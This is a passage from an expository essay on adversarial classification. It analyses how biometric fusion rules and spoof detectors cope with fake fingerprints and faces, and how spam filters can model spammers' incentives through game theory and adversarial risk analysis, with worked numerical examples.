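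These results still confirm that one fake trait can be enough to fool the system. A system that accepts 1% of ordinary impostors and 21% of people with a silicone finger has a serious weakness. But Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, concluded that the perfect-copy assumption can be too pessimistic and may lead designers to make overly conservative choices.

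Akhtar also wrote that the Extended LLR did significantly worse than the plain LLR against real fakes, but the thesis's figures show a smaller problem. At a FAR of 0.1%, the Extended LLR accepted 56.1% of latex fingerprints and the plain LLR 56.2%. For silicone, the rates were 9.6% and 10.0%. The Extended LLR did worse because it rejected more genuine users, especially in the silicone collection, while adding almost no protection.

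### One number for the quality of a fake

Making fakes is slow, and a designer can't make every kind. Akhtar and colleagues therefore proposed in 2011 to simulate fakes of any quality with a single number α, which they called the fake strength. If genuine and impostor scores both follow bell curves, the fake scores follow a bell curve with

mean = α × (genuine mean) + (1 − α) × (impostor mean)

and a standard deviation that they blend in the same way. At α = 0, the fake is no better than the impostor's own finger, and at α = 1 it is a perfect copy. They had to assume this form because the public collections of fake fingerprints didn't record whose finger each fake copied, so nobody could compute its score against the right template.

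This model produced the earlier result, in which a strength just over 15% was enough for a system with a FAR of 1% to accept more than half of the fake fingerprints. The tests included strengths of 10% and 20% but none in between, so the 15% figure is read from the line joining those two results.

Even fakes with a strength of 15% can be dangerous, because strength is measured relative to the distance between the impostor and genuine means, while the threshold depends on the spread of the impostor scores. Suppose a single matcher's impostor scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a FAR of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33. If genuine scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, fakes with a strength of 15% average 0.6, and the system accepts 4% of them. If genuine scores have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, fakes of the same strength average 3, and the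 system accepts 66%. An excellent matcher can thus be more vulnerable to poor fakes than a mediocre one if its designer sets the threshold only by the FAR. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that strengths for different traits aren't comparable, so a fake face with a strength of 15% may be easier or harder to make than a fake fingerprint with the same strength.

*Evaluation of Multimodal Biometric Score Fusion Rules under Spoof Attacks*, published the next year (2012), uses a related method that blends individual scores. Each fake score is α times a random genuine score plus 1 − α times a random impostor score. According to the abstract, this method ranked fusion rules correctly by their robustness to realistic fakes. However, the simulated scores vary too little. If genuine and impostor scores both have a standard deviation of 1, blending them with α = 0.4 gives fake scores with a standard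 deviation of 0.72. Scores from actual fake fingerprints vary much more. Most are little better than an ordinary impostor's, and a few are almost as good as the real finger's.

### A random blend

The 2016 paper by Biggio and colleagues fixes this by making α random. Every fake score is still

fake score = α × (genuine score) + (1 − α) × (impostor score)

but each fake gets its own α, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The designer sets its mean and its standard deviation. The mean says how good the fakes are on average, and the standard deviation says how much they vary. With a standard deviation of zero, this is the 2012 model. With the largest possible standard deviation, α is always 0 or 1, so every fake either fails completely or succeeds completely, as in the Extended LLR.

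They call this a meta-model because they fitted it to the results of earlier experiments, covering nine collections of fake fingerprints and faces. The mean of α follows from the average scores. For example, if impostors average 0, genuine users 4 and fakes 1.6, the mean of α is 0.4. A similar formula gives the standard deviation. For each trait, the fitted values fell into three groups, which they labelled low, medium and high risk.

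| Scenario | Mean of α | Standard deviation | Fakes with α above 0.5 | Attacks in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, low | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.3% | Silicone (2009), alginate |
| Fingerprint, medium | 0.23 | 0.20 | 12% | Gelatin |
| Fingerprint, high | 0.40 | 0.26 | 36% | Silicone (2011), latex |
| Face, low | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01% | Personal photos, 3D masks |
| Face, medium | 0.78 | 0.19 | 90% | Printed photos |
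| Face, high | 0.91 | 0.11 | 99% | Laptop photos |

They report that fakes made with the same technique get similar values even with different sensors, matchers and users. If so, a designer can use this table's values for latex to simulate latex fingers on a new system without making any. But silicone appears in both the low and the high groups, so knowing the material isn't always enough to choose the values.

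The standard deviation of α can matter as much as its mean. In the earlier bell-curve example, the plain rule accepts 69% of perfect fake fingerprints. If every fake has α = 0.4, the rule accepts about 2%. If α has the same mean but varies as in the high-risk scenario, the rule accepts about 10%, because the best fakes are far better than average.

Biggio and colleagues built two fusion rules on the model. The α-LLR is a likelihood ratio rule like the Extended LLR, but its attack component describes high-risk fakes instead of perfect ones. The α-SVM-RBF is a support vector machine trained on impostor scores that include simulated high-risk fakes, and its kernel allows curved boundaries.

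### Ten rules against unseen fakes

To test these rules, the researchers used fakes that had played no part in building the model. The fingerprints came from LivDet15, a dataset from a 2015 competition in detecting fake fingers, which included fakes made of materials such as gelatin, silicone and modelling dough. The faces came from CASIA, a dataset of 50 people in which attackers used bent photos, photos with the eyes cut out so that the attacker could blink, and videos played on a mobile device. The researchers paired fingerprints with faces to create virtual users, trained the rules on 40% of them and tested on the rest. They repeated this 25 times with different pairings and splits.

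The table compares ten rules, each with its threshold set to reject 2% of genuine users. The figures are percentages accepted, with standard deviations over the 25 runs. The GFAR counts ordinary impostors as half of all impostors and each kind of fake as a quarter.

| Rule | Ordinary impostors | Fake fingerprints | Fake faces | GFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 23.2 ± 14.4 | 15.3 ± 14.0 | 9.6 ± 6.1 |
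| Weighted sum | 0.0 | 25.8 ± 16.2 | 13.2 ± 13.5 | 9.8 ± 6.2 |
| Product | 0.0 | 23.4 ± 15.9 | 4.9 ± 6.9 | 7.1 ± 4.8 |
| Minimum | 3.8 | 53.5 ± 25.6 | 9.3 ± 13.8 | 17.6 ± 9.3 |
| Plain LLR | 0.0 | 37.8 ± 21.6 | 3.1 ± 4.6 | 10.2 ± 6.1 |
| SVM-RBF | 0.0 | 42.0 ± 20.6 | 5.5 ± 5.4 | 11.9 ± 6.2 |
| Extended LLR | 0.4 | 49.8 ± 28.3 | 4.0 ± 7.4 | 13.7 ± 8.2 |
| Uniform LLR | 0.1 | 47.4 ± 27.2 | 5.2 ± 8.1 | 13.2 ± 8.1 |
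| α-LLR | 0.1 | 31.9 ± 26.5 | 3.3 ± 7.4 | 8.8 ± 7.6 |
| α-SVM-RBF | 0.0 | 17.9 ± 12.2 | 19.1 ± 29.5 | 9.3 ± 9.4 |

In this test, the two older hardened rules, the Extended and Uniform LLR, accepted more fake fingerprints than the plain LLR they were meant to improve on, and slightly more fake faces and ordinary impostors. The α-LLR, which has a more realistic attack component, accepted fewer fake fingerprints than the plain LLR and about the same share of fake faces.

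The α-SVM-RBF was the best rule against fake fingerprints and the worst against fake faces. Its standard deviation of 29.5 points for faces suggests that it accepted few of them in most runs and many in some. This may be because the simulated fake faces scored almost as high as real ones, while the CASIA faces scored in the middle of the range. The training data would then have contained few attacks with middling face scores, so the SVM's boundary could have fallen almost anywhere in that region.

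The product rule, which multiplies the two scores and does not model attacks, has the lowest GFAR. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to its boundary, which fits closely around the scores of genuine users. Under this rule, a high score on one trait helps less if the other score is low. They expect trained rules to do better across a wider range of systems, because a fixed rule works well only when the scores happen to suit it. The minimum rule is less strict than it sounds. It accepts a claim only if the lower of the two scores passes a threshold, but the designer has to set that threshold very low to avoid rejecting too many genuine users.

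The large standard deviations make it hard to rank the rules with confidence. The differences between rules could vary less than the standard deviations suggest, because all the rules were tested on the same runs, but Biggio and colleagues don't report those differences for each run. All 25 runs also used the same 50 people's faces and 500 fingers, so they don't show how the rules would perform with other people.

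The simulated error rates were close to the real ones for fingerprints but far off for faces. In the simulation of high-risk attacks, the plain LLR accepted 42% of fake fingerprints and 52% of fake faces. With the unseen fakes, it accepted 38% and 3%. The LivDet15 fingerprints were only a little weaker than the high-risk scenario, with a mean α of 0.32, but the CASIA faces were much weaker, with a mean of 0.33 instead of 0.91. A designer who picked the rule with the lowest simulated GFAR would have chosen the α-SVM-RBF, which did reasonably well against the real fakes, coming third, but did worse than multiplying the scores.

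### How a wrong guess moves the boundary

Preparing a system for perfect fakes can make it more vulnerable to imperfect ones, because after hardening the system, the designer has to lower the threshold to keep accepting the same share of genuine users.

The bell-curve example shows how this works. Genuine users average 2 on the face and 4 on the fingerprint, and ordinary impostors average 0 on both. Suppose the designer assumes that half of all impostors have a perfect fake fingerprint, and sets the threshold so that the system still accepts 92% of genuine users. The minimum face score then depends on the fingerprint score as follows:

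| Fingerprint score | Face score needed, plain rule | Face score needed, hardened rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (typical genuine user) | −1.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 (halfway) | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The hardened rule requires a better face match than the plain rule when the fingerprint match is excellent, because the fingerprint may be fake. To make up for the genuine users it rejects this way, it accepts a weaker face match when the fingerprint match is mediocre. Few attackers benefit from this leniency if fakes are perfect, but attackers with mediocre fakes do. With a fingerprint score of 2, an impostor's own face is good enough 18% of the time, compared with 0.2% under the plain rule.

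The next table extends this to fakes of different quality. A quality of 50% means that the average fake fingerprint scores halfway between impostors and genuine users. The scores of fakes have a standard deviation of 1 at every quality. The last column is for a designer who expected fakes of 50% quality instead of perfect ones. All three rules accept 92% of genuine users.

| Quality of the real fakes | Plain rule | Hardened against perfect fakes | Hardened against 50% fakes |
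|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary impostor) | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 9.7% | 16% | 7.8% |
| 75% | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| 100% | 69% | 28% | 50% |

Hardening a rule against perfect fakes helps a lot if the fakes are nearly perfect, but does harm if they are only halfway to genuine or worse. This matches the ten-rule test, where the actual fake fingerprints were about a third of the way to genuine and the Extended LLR did worse than the plain LLR. Overestimating attackers is therefore not a safe default. The perfect fake is the worst attack against the plain rule, but a rule built only for that attack has different weak spots.

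Preparing for mediocre fakes does less harm if the guess is wrong. In this example, the rule in the last column does about as well as the plain rule against poor fakes and better against good ones, but it stops far fewer perfect fakes than a rule designed for them.

In *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021) study this kind of mismatch in general, for likelihood ratio tests whose assumed distributions are slightly wrong. They work out how much more slowly, in the worst case, the error probabilities fall as the test collects more observations. Their analysis covers true distributions that are close to the assumed ones, so it does not apply when the designer has modelled a silicone finger as a perfect copy of the real one.

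### Would a family of attacks be better than one?

Designers could train a rule on many simulated attacks instead of one. The random-blend model can produce a continuous family of attacks, from useless fakes to perfect ones, and a rule trained on all of them should have fewer weak spots. The ten-rule comparison doesn't test this, because Biggio and colleagues trained both of their new rules on the high-risk scenario alone and used the family only for evaluation.

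Suppose the designer in the bell-curve example again assumes that half of all impostors use a fake fingerprint, but now expects qualities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% equally often. At the same acceptance rate for genuine users, the resulting rule accepts 2.7%, 9.6%, 21% and 33% of these fakes. Its average of 17% is the lowest of the four rules, compared with 19% for the rule hardened against perfect fakes, 21% for the one hardened against 50% fakes, and 29% for the plain rule. It also accepts 0.4% of ordinary impostors. The new rule never does very badly, although some other rule does better at three of the four qualities.

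So the reply is right as far as it goes, but a generative classifier can't treat a family as anything more than one broad attack. If the designer gives each attack q₁, q₂ and so on a weight w₁, w₂ and so on, the attack component is

q(x) = w₁q₁(x) + w₂q₂(x) + …

The designer now has to choose the weights instead of an attack. Giving most of the weight to fakes that never appear would bring back the original problem in a milder form.

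A family of simulated attacks also protects only against the attacks it contains. In this example, the quality of the fake fingerprint varies, but the impostor always shows their own face. If an attacker with a perfect fake fingerprint adds a fake face of only 50% quality, the rule accepts the attack 69% of the time instead of 33%. The random-blend model is limited too, because its fake scores always fall between impostor and genuine scores. An attacker who stole and replayed the system's stored image could score higher than the real user ever does.

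Biggio and colleagues found that when they simulated the whole family, the error curves for the unseen LivDet15 and CASIA fakes almost always fell within the predicted range. They take this as evidence that the model can predict the effect of new attacks, but the evidence is weak because the family runs from fakes that are no better than an impostor's own trait to perfect copies. In Akhtar's results, with a FAR of 1%, the range for fake fingerprints would have stretched from 1% to about 95%, so both the 21% for silicone and the 65% for latex would have counted as correct predictions. A designer can learn from the range how bad an attack could get, but little about how bad the next one will be.

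### Unseen spoofs in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has mostly moved from fusion rules to presentation attack detectors, which examine the image itself to judge whether a finger or face is real. These detectors have the same problem because they learn from fakes that their designers have collected or simulated.

The Cagliari group helps to run LivDet, a recurring competition for detectors of fake fingerprints. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the organisers supplied no training data, so each team had to choose its own. Some test fakes came from moulds made with the finger owner's help. Others came from ScreenSpoof, in which the attacker photographs a fingerprint left on a smartphone screen and makes a mould from the photo. The table gives the results for the part of the competition that tested detection alone, as ranges over two scanners.

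| Team | Fakes made with the owner's help, missed | ScreenSpoof fakes, missed | Real fingers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIIOV Technology | 7% | 46–49% | 1–2% |
| Dermalog | 1–3% | 40–58% | 1–2% |
| UNIFESP | 8–15% | 13–28% | 2–13% |

JIIOV trained its detector on real fakes from six earlier rounds, its own data and synthetic data from a generative model, but the detector still missed nearly half of the ScreenSpoof fakes. These fakes may not have been entirely new to it, since ScreenSpoof dates from 2022 at the latest and the training data included the 2023 round. When JIIOV combined detection with fingerprint matching, which is closer to what an attacker would face, the system accepted 4–5% of the fakes made with the owner's help and 26–30% of the ScreenSpoof fakes, about a sixfold difference. Orrù and colleagues conclude that the problem of generalising to new fakes "remains unresolved".

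Face detectors sometimes do much better. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues bought 28 stretchy masks from an online shop, each printed with a photo of a face, and had people wear them in front of a smartphone. They tested five existing detectors that had not been trained on such masks. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector accepts equals the share of real faces it rejects. Across the five detectors, it ranged from 2% to 17% for masks worn over the face and from 4% to 28% for masks worn on the back of the head.

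A detector can thus easily catch an attack that is new to it, if the attack leaves traces similar to those of older ones. But it is hard to know in advance which detector will work on a new attack. The worst one had a standard deviation of 21 to 32 points, depending only on which three of four public collections its designers had trained it on. The equal error rate also overstates how well a detector would perform in practice, because finding the right threshold requires examples of the new attack.

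Simulated attacks have become far more realistic than scores drawn from a curve, but producing them depends on examples of real attacks. *Conditional Synthetic Live and Spoof Fingerprint Generation* (2025) presents a system that turns an image of a real-looking fingerprint into an image of a fake made from any of eight materials, including latex, gelatin and wood glue. The system needed between 297 and 2,417 images of actual fakes to learn what each material looks like, so it can produce more examples of a known attack but not of one that uses a new material.

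Synthetic fakes can still usefully supplement real ones. In *A Multi-domain Image Translative Diffusion StyleGAN for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2025), adding synthetic images of printed eyes and cosmetic contact lenses to real data improved detection, including on kinds of data the detector hadn't seen in training. But when the researchers trained each new image generator only on the output of the previous one, adding the synthetic images had begun to make detection worse by the fourth generation.

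*DINO-VPT* (2026) also uses the family approach, in this case to detect fake faces. During training, its program turns some real faces into several kinds of simulated fakes. It distorts colours to imitate printed photos, adds wavy interference patterns to imitate screens, and warps faces to imitate digital face swaps. The designers left out adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to fool a particular kind of classifier, because they could not reliably imitate how such attacks look.

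Another option is to stop simulating attacks. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) trains a detector using only images of real faces and tests it on one type of attack at a time, with 14 types in one collection and 7 in another. The aim is to draw the boundary closely around genuine users instead of around an expected attack, much as the product rule did by accident. Such a detector doesn't depend on guessing the attack correctly, but it also can't use accurate information about likely attacks.

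## Can the attack be predicted from the attacker's incentives?

A designer can consider what an attacker gains from getting an item accepted and loses by making each change, then work out which changes are worth making, instead of assuming what attacks look like. A spammer, for example, won't edit a message so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Dalvi and colleagues pioneered this approach in their 2004 spam study.

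### The 2004 game

The study treats filtering as a game between the filter's designer and a spammer. In the experiments, the designer gains 1 for a correct label, loses 1 for delivering a spam message, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate one. The spammer gains 20 from each spam message delivered but loses some of that gain with each change, at a rate of 1 per added word in the simplest version. The game also includes the designer's expense of measuring features. This hardly matters for email, but it would in counter-terrorism, where an extra check may need staff and expensive equipment.

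Game theorists would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but finding it is generally infeasible. Even with five words, there are 32 possible messages and more than four billion ways to label them. An equilibrium is also no guide to playing against an opponent who plays badly. Dalvi and colleagues therefore analysed three moves: the designer trains a filter, the spammer attacks it, and the designer replies.

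In the first move, the designer trains naive Bayes as if there were no spammer and sets the threshold from the gains and losses. If the loss from blocking a legitimate message is 10, the filter should block a message only if it is more than (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold is about 500.

In the second move, the spammer looks for the cheapest change that gets a blocked message delivered. On a logarithmic scale, the message lies some distance on the wrong side of the threshold, which the study calls the gap. Change i closes gᵢ of the gap and costs cᵢ, so the spammer's problem is to

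minimise Σ cᵢ over the chosen changes, subject to Σ gᵢ ≥ gap

If every change costs the same, the spammer can make the most effective changes first. If costs differ, choosing the changes is a version of the knapsack problem. Nobody knows a fast exact method for this problem, but rounding the logarithms to a grid gives a good approximation quickly. The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth, and otherwise sends the message unchanged.

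Suppose a spammer faces the three-word filter from the first section, with a threshold of 1. Adding a word costs the spammer 1, misspelling "free" costs 2 and misspelling "prize" costs 3, because a misspelt offer loses some buyers. A message with "free" and "prize" has a gap of 4.1. Adding "meeting" and misspelling "prize" each reduce the gap by 2.5, and misspelling "free" reduces it by 2.2. Any two of these changes are enough, and the pair with the lowest cost is adding "meeting" and misspelling "free", for a total of 3. In the earlier simulation, the designer simply assumed that spammers would misspell "prize".

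### The classifier's reply

In the third move, the designer works out which original messages the spammer could have turned into the one that arrived. The new probability of a message x′ in spam is the sum of the old probabilities of all the originals that the spammer would turn into x′, including x′ itself if the spammer would leave it alone. This is the sum from the section on building an attack into training, with every P(x → x′) equal to 0 or 1 because the designer knows exactly what the spammer will do. The designer also no longer has to guess the attack prior separately, since the analysis determines which messages the spammer changes.

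The table works this out for all eight combinations of the three words.

| Tracked words in the message | Share of legitimate mail | Share of spam before the attack | Share of spam after the attack | Plain filter | Filter after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% | delivers | delivers |
| meeting | 34.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | delivers | delivers |
| free | 5.7% | 28.5% | 0% | blocks | delivers |
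| prize | 2.7% | 19.0% | 0% | blocks | delivers |
| free, prize | 0.3% | 19.0% | 0% | blocks | delivers |
| free, meeting | 3.8% | 1.5% | 30.0% | delivers | blocks |
| prize, meeting | 1.8% | 1.0% | 40.0% | delivers | blocks |
| all three | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0% | blocks | delivers |

The attack gets all spam past the plain filter. A filter adjusted for the attack then catches 70% of the spam and blocks 5.6% of legitimate mail. That is better than the plain filter's results before the attack, when it caught 67.5% of spam and blocked 8.9% of legitimate mail.

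But the new filter also delivers every message that contains "free" and "prize" without "meeting". The designer concluded that no spammer would send such a message undisguised, so its sender must be legitimate. If spammers stopped disguising their messages, this filter would catch only 2.5% of spam.

With thousands of words, a program can't check every possible original. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if the easiest disguise for a message takes several changes, a message that already has some of those changes has the same easiest disguise. The program can therefore start with originals one change away and build up from there. Stopping at one change underestimates how common a message is in spam, but they found that this worked well in practice. For "prize" with "meeting", the estimate is 21% instead of 40%, which is still high enough to block the message.

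### The 2004 spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two email collections. The larger one, Ling-Spam, has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The researchers simulated three kinds of spammer. The first could add up to 20 words, the second could add words totaling up to 200 characters, and the third could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a dictionary.

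The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through, for each cost of blocking a legitimate message.

| Attack | Filter | Cost of 10 | Cost of 100 | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words | Plain | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words | After the reply | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Added characters | Plain | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Added characters | After the reply | 94 | 124 | 165 |
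| Synonyms | Plain | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Synonyms | After the reply | 164 | 196 | 229 |

The reply brought the number of missed messages back almost exactly to its pre-attack level when the spammer added words or characters. This makes sense because the spammer had no need to disguise the 94 messages that the plain filter already missed, so they were sent unchanged, and knowing about the attack doesn't make them easier to recognise. The reply helped less against synonyms. It blocked one legitimate message in the synonym test and none in the other tests, while the plain filter blocked one or two.

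These tests simulated a spammer with exactly the gains and costs that the designer assumed, so they measure how well the method works when those assumptions are correct.

### What the game assumes

The analysis assumes that each side knows the other's gains and costs, and that the spammer knows every probability in the filter. It also assumes that the training mail is clean, that the spammer always finds the best attack, and that the spammer expects a plain filter and doesn't foresee the designer's reply. Dalvi and colleagues admit that complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, but think that each side can usually make a rough guess about the other.

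The analysis stops after one exchange, although real spammers would respond to the new filter. When the researchers let the two sides continue, the filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled.

Later researchers mainly objected to the assumption of shared knowledge. Rios Insua and colleagues argue that this assumption is hard to justify in security, where each side tries to hide its aims and methods from the other.

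### Adversarial risk analysis

*Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) also sums over originals, but it doesn't assume that the designer knows the spammer's gains and costs. The designer describes them with probability distributions instead. This is an example of adversarial risk analysis, a method for advising one side of a conflict while treating the other side's decisions as random.

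If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule is to block x′ when

P(M) Σ p(x | M) P(x → x′) > P(L) p(x′ | L), summed over all originals x that could lead to x′

Here P(x → x′) can be any value between 0 and 1, depending on the designer's beliefs about the spammer. If the mistakes aren't equally bad, the designer multiplies the right-hand side by a constant, such as the 5.5 from the 2004 game. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020) point out in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* that when the designer knows the spammer's gains and costs, every P(x → x′) is 0 or 1 and the rule is the same as in 2004.

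To estimate P(x → x′), the designer simulates many spammers who all start with x:

1. Draw the spammer's gain from a delivered message, loss from a blocked one, cost per word and appetite for risk.
2. For each possible change, draw the probability p that the spammer expects the filter to block the result.
3. Choose the change with the highest expected utility, p × u(blocked) + (1 − p) × u(delivered), where u includes the cost of the change.

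If 620 of 1,000 simulated spammers turn x into x′, the estimate is 0.62.

The second step is the hardest because it concerns what the spammer believes about the filter. Naveiro and colleagues suggest starting from the designer's own probability that the altered message is spam and spreading p around that value. A wider spread represents more doubt about what the spammer knows.

### One inserted word

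Suppose a spammer can add at most one word to a message. A message with k tracked words then has only k + 1 possible originals, which are the message itself and the k versions with one of those words missing.

In the three-word filter, a message with "free" and "meeting" could originally have contained both words, only "free" or only "meeting". In the table, these originals make up 1.5%, 28.5% and 1.5% of spam. If nobody adds "free" to a message, and a spammer whose message contains only "free" adds "meeting" with probability P, the observed message makes up 1.5% + 28.5% × P of spam, compared with 3.8% of legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, the filter should block the message once P is above 8%.

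Messages with "free" alone make up 28.5% × (1 − P) of spam and 5.7% of legitimate mail, so the filter should block them as long as P is below 80%. For any P between 8% and 80%, the filter blocks both the disguised and the undisguised message, so the designer doesn't need a precise estimate of P. If the designer is certain that every spammer adds "meeting", the filter delivers the undisguised message, as in the 2004 game, so some doubt about the spammer makes this filter safer.

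### Results on Spambase

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. They recorded which of 54 words each email contained. In this experiment, described in the first section, one added word raised the share of spam that naive Bayes missed from 19% to 50%. The hardened filter missed 17.7% of the attacked spam.

The filter's attack probabilities came from an assumed spammer who gains about 5 from a delivered message, loses about 5 from a blocked one and loses between 0.4 and 0.6 for each added word. The spammer in the test had values at the centre of these distributions. The test therefore favours the method, though less than in 2004, because the designer knew only the distributions, not the spammer's exact values.

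Another test used three collections and allowed up to two added words. The filter sampled half as many originals as were possible, to save time.

| Collection | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, hardened | Spam missed, plain | Spam missed, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

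In another experiment, Naveiro and colleagues gave the spammer beliefs about the filter that differed from what the designer expected. When the difference was small, a game-theoretic filter that assumed exact knowledge did about as well as one that allowed for a little uncertainty. As the difference grew, the filter that allowed for uncertainty did better, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. But overestimating the uncertainty reduced accuracy against a spammer who behaved as expected. These tests varied only the spammer's beliefs, so they don't show what happens if the designer is wrong about the spammer's aims or costs.

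### Moving the correction into training

Most of the method's computation happens when a message arrives, because it has to go through the possible originals and simulate spammers for each one. If spammers can add only one word, a Spambase message has at most 55 possible originals, but if they can change any number of the 54 words, it has 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion. Sampling the originals reduces the computation, but accuracy falls if the sample is too small. In the one-word test, accuracy was 91.9% with all the originals, 90.5% with a sample of half of them and 84.1% with a sample of a tenth.

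The rule also requires p(x | M), which only generative classifiers provide. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego describe a version for other classifiers. When a message arrives, the program draws ordinary messages, simulates what a spammer would do to each, and keeps those whose altered form closely resembles the new message. The unaltered versions of the messages it keeps are plausible originals of the new message, so the program classifies them and averages the results.

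They tested this on Spambase with a spammer who could add or remove up to two words, using 20 plausible originals for each message. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean mail, no defence | Attacked mail, no defence | Attacked mail, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% | 92.4% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% | 91.7% |
| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
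| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% | 82.0% |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, was the most accurate of the four on clean mail and the least accurate under attack. The defence restored only about half of the accuracy the forest had lost.

For larger problems, such as classifying images, even sampling originals takes too long, so Gallego and colleagues simulate the attacker during training. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego describe this method for classifiers that learn by small adjustments to their weights, such as logistic regression and neural networks. The program trains on equal amounts of clean and attacked data and adds random noise to each adjustment. This produces several plausible sets of weights, and the program averages their predictions. The noise also represents the attacker's incomplete knowledge of the classifier, because the simulated attacks target a range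 of possible classifiers rather than the exact one in use.

On Spambase, the researchers averaged five sets of weights. The defence raised accuracy on attacked mail from 70.5% to 94.6% for logistic regression and from 63.6% to 96.0% for a neural network. Both gains are larger than those in the table for the same kinds of classifier, although the undefended versions differ slightly because the researchers changed the training method. They attacked the test mail in the same way as before, so the results don't show how the classifiers would cope with a different kind of spammer.

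If the designer simulates the attack during training, they have to retrain the classifier whenever the attacker's behaviour changes. Running the simulation when messages arrive lets them update their assumptions about the attacker immediately. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego recommend choosing between the two based on how much computing time the application allows.

*A framework for robustifying linear regression models against adversarial manipulations* (Arce, Lopez Amado and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from classification to models that predict a number, where an attacker can also gain by altering the inputs.

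### Bayesian games

Game theory models unknown motives with Bayesian games, in which each player has a type that determines their gains and beliefs and that only they know. For example, one type of spammer might earn a lot from each delivered message and another very little. The solution is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which each type of each player does the best it can against the other player's strategy.

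Rios Insua and colleagues object that this still assumes too much shared knowledge. Both sides must agree on how common each type is, and each must know that the other agrees. Adversarial risk analysis needs only the designer's own estimate, which the spammer doesn't have to share or even know about.

The two approaches can predict very different attacks. Suppose the only possible attack on the three-word filter is to add "meeting" to a message with "free", at a cost of 1. Sixty per cent of such messages come from committed spammers, who gain 20 from each delivery. The rest come from casual spammers, who gain only 0.5 and so never add the word. If the designer thinks spammers expect a plain filter, P is 60%, which is between 8% and 80%, so the filter blocks both versions of the message.

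In a Bayesian game, the committed spammers would foresee this and stop adding "meeting", since it would no longer work. But blocking messages with both words would then serve no purpose, and once the filter stopped blocking them, adding "meeting" would work again. In equilibrium, committed spammers add it to about 13% of these messages, which brings P down to 8%. The filter delivers a random 5% of messages with both words, just enough to make adding the word worthwhile. This prediction accounts for the spammers' foresight, but it is right only if both sides reason this way from the same figures.

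Adversarial risk analysis can also account for a spammer who thinks ahead. The designer then has to model what the spammer thinks about the filter, which depends on what the spammer thinks the designer expects, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the designer has no more information and using a distribution there that favours no particular answer.

### Are motives easier to guess than attacks?

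These methods replace a guess about the attack with a guess about the attacker's motives, which are arguably easier to bound. A designer may not know what a spammer earns from a delivered message, but can be fairly sure that the spammer won't spend more than that on disguising it. If the gain is 20 and each added word costs 1, the spammer won't add more than 20 words. A rough estimate can also be enough, because the filter in the one-word example makes the same decisions over a wide range of attack probabilities.

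However, the designer can't work out from a limit on the total cost which changes the spammer will make. That depends on the relative costs of the changes, and a mistake about them can ruin the defence. Suppose the designer adjusts the filter to counter the attack in the 2004 example, but adding "meeting" actually costs spammers 6 instead of 1, because an out-of-place word puts buyers off. They will misspell "free" and "prize" instead, and 95% of spam will contain none of the three words. The filter will catch only 3.5% of spam, even though the designer was right about what the spammers wanted, what they gained and what misspelling cost them.

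A designer who is unsure about this cost can give each possibility a probability of one half. The resulting filter catches 98.5% of spam in either case, but it also blocks 57% of legitimate mail. A filter that uses more words would have more evidence and should block less legitimate mail, but it would still be less accurate than if the designer knew the cost.

The effort an attack takes also changes, as it did when chatbots made it easy to rewrite a whole message. Not all attackers calculate carefully, and Dalvi and colleagues expected that real attackers would often choose attacks that weren't the best available.

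The experiments can't show how well designers guess attackers' motives, because every attacker was simulated with the same kind of model as the defence. In a better test, a designer would write down the attacker's costs in advance and use them to predict the changes in a later archive of real spam.

Incentives are probably most useful for deciding which attacks to take seriously and how much weight to give each. In a biometric system, for example, an impostor might fake the fingerprint rather than the face because that is cheaper or more likely to work. Incentives are much less useful for predicting how good the fake will be, since every impostor wants a perfect copy.

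## Why do some attacks succeed even when the attack was modelled correctly?

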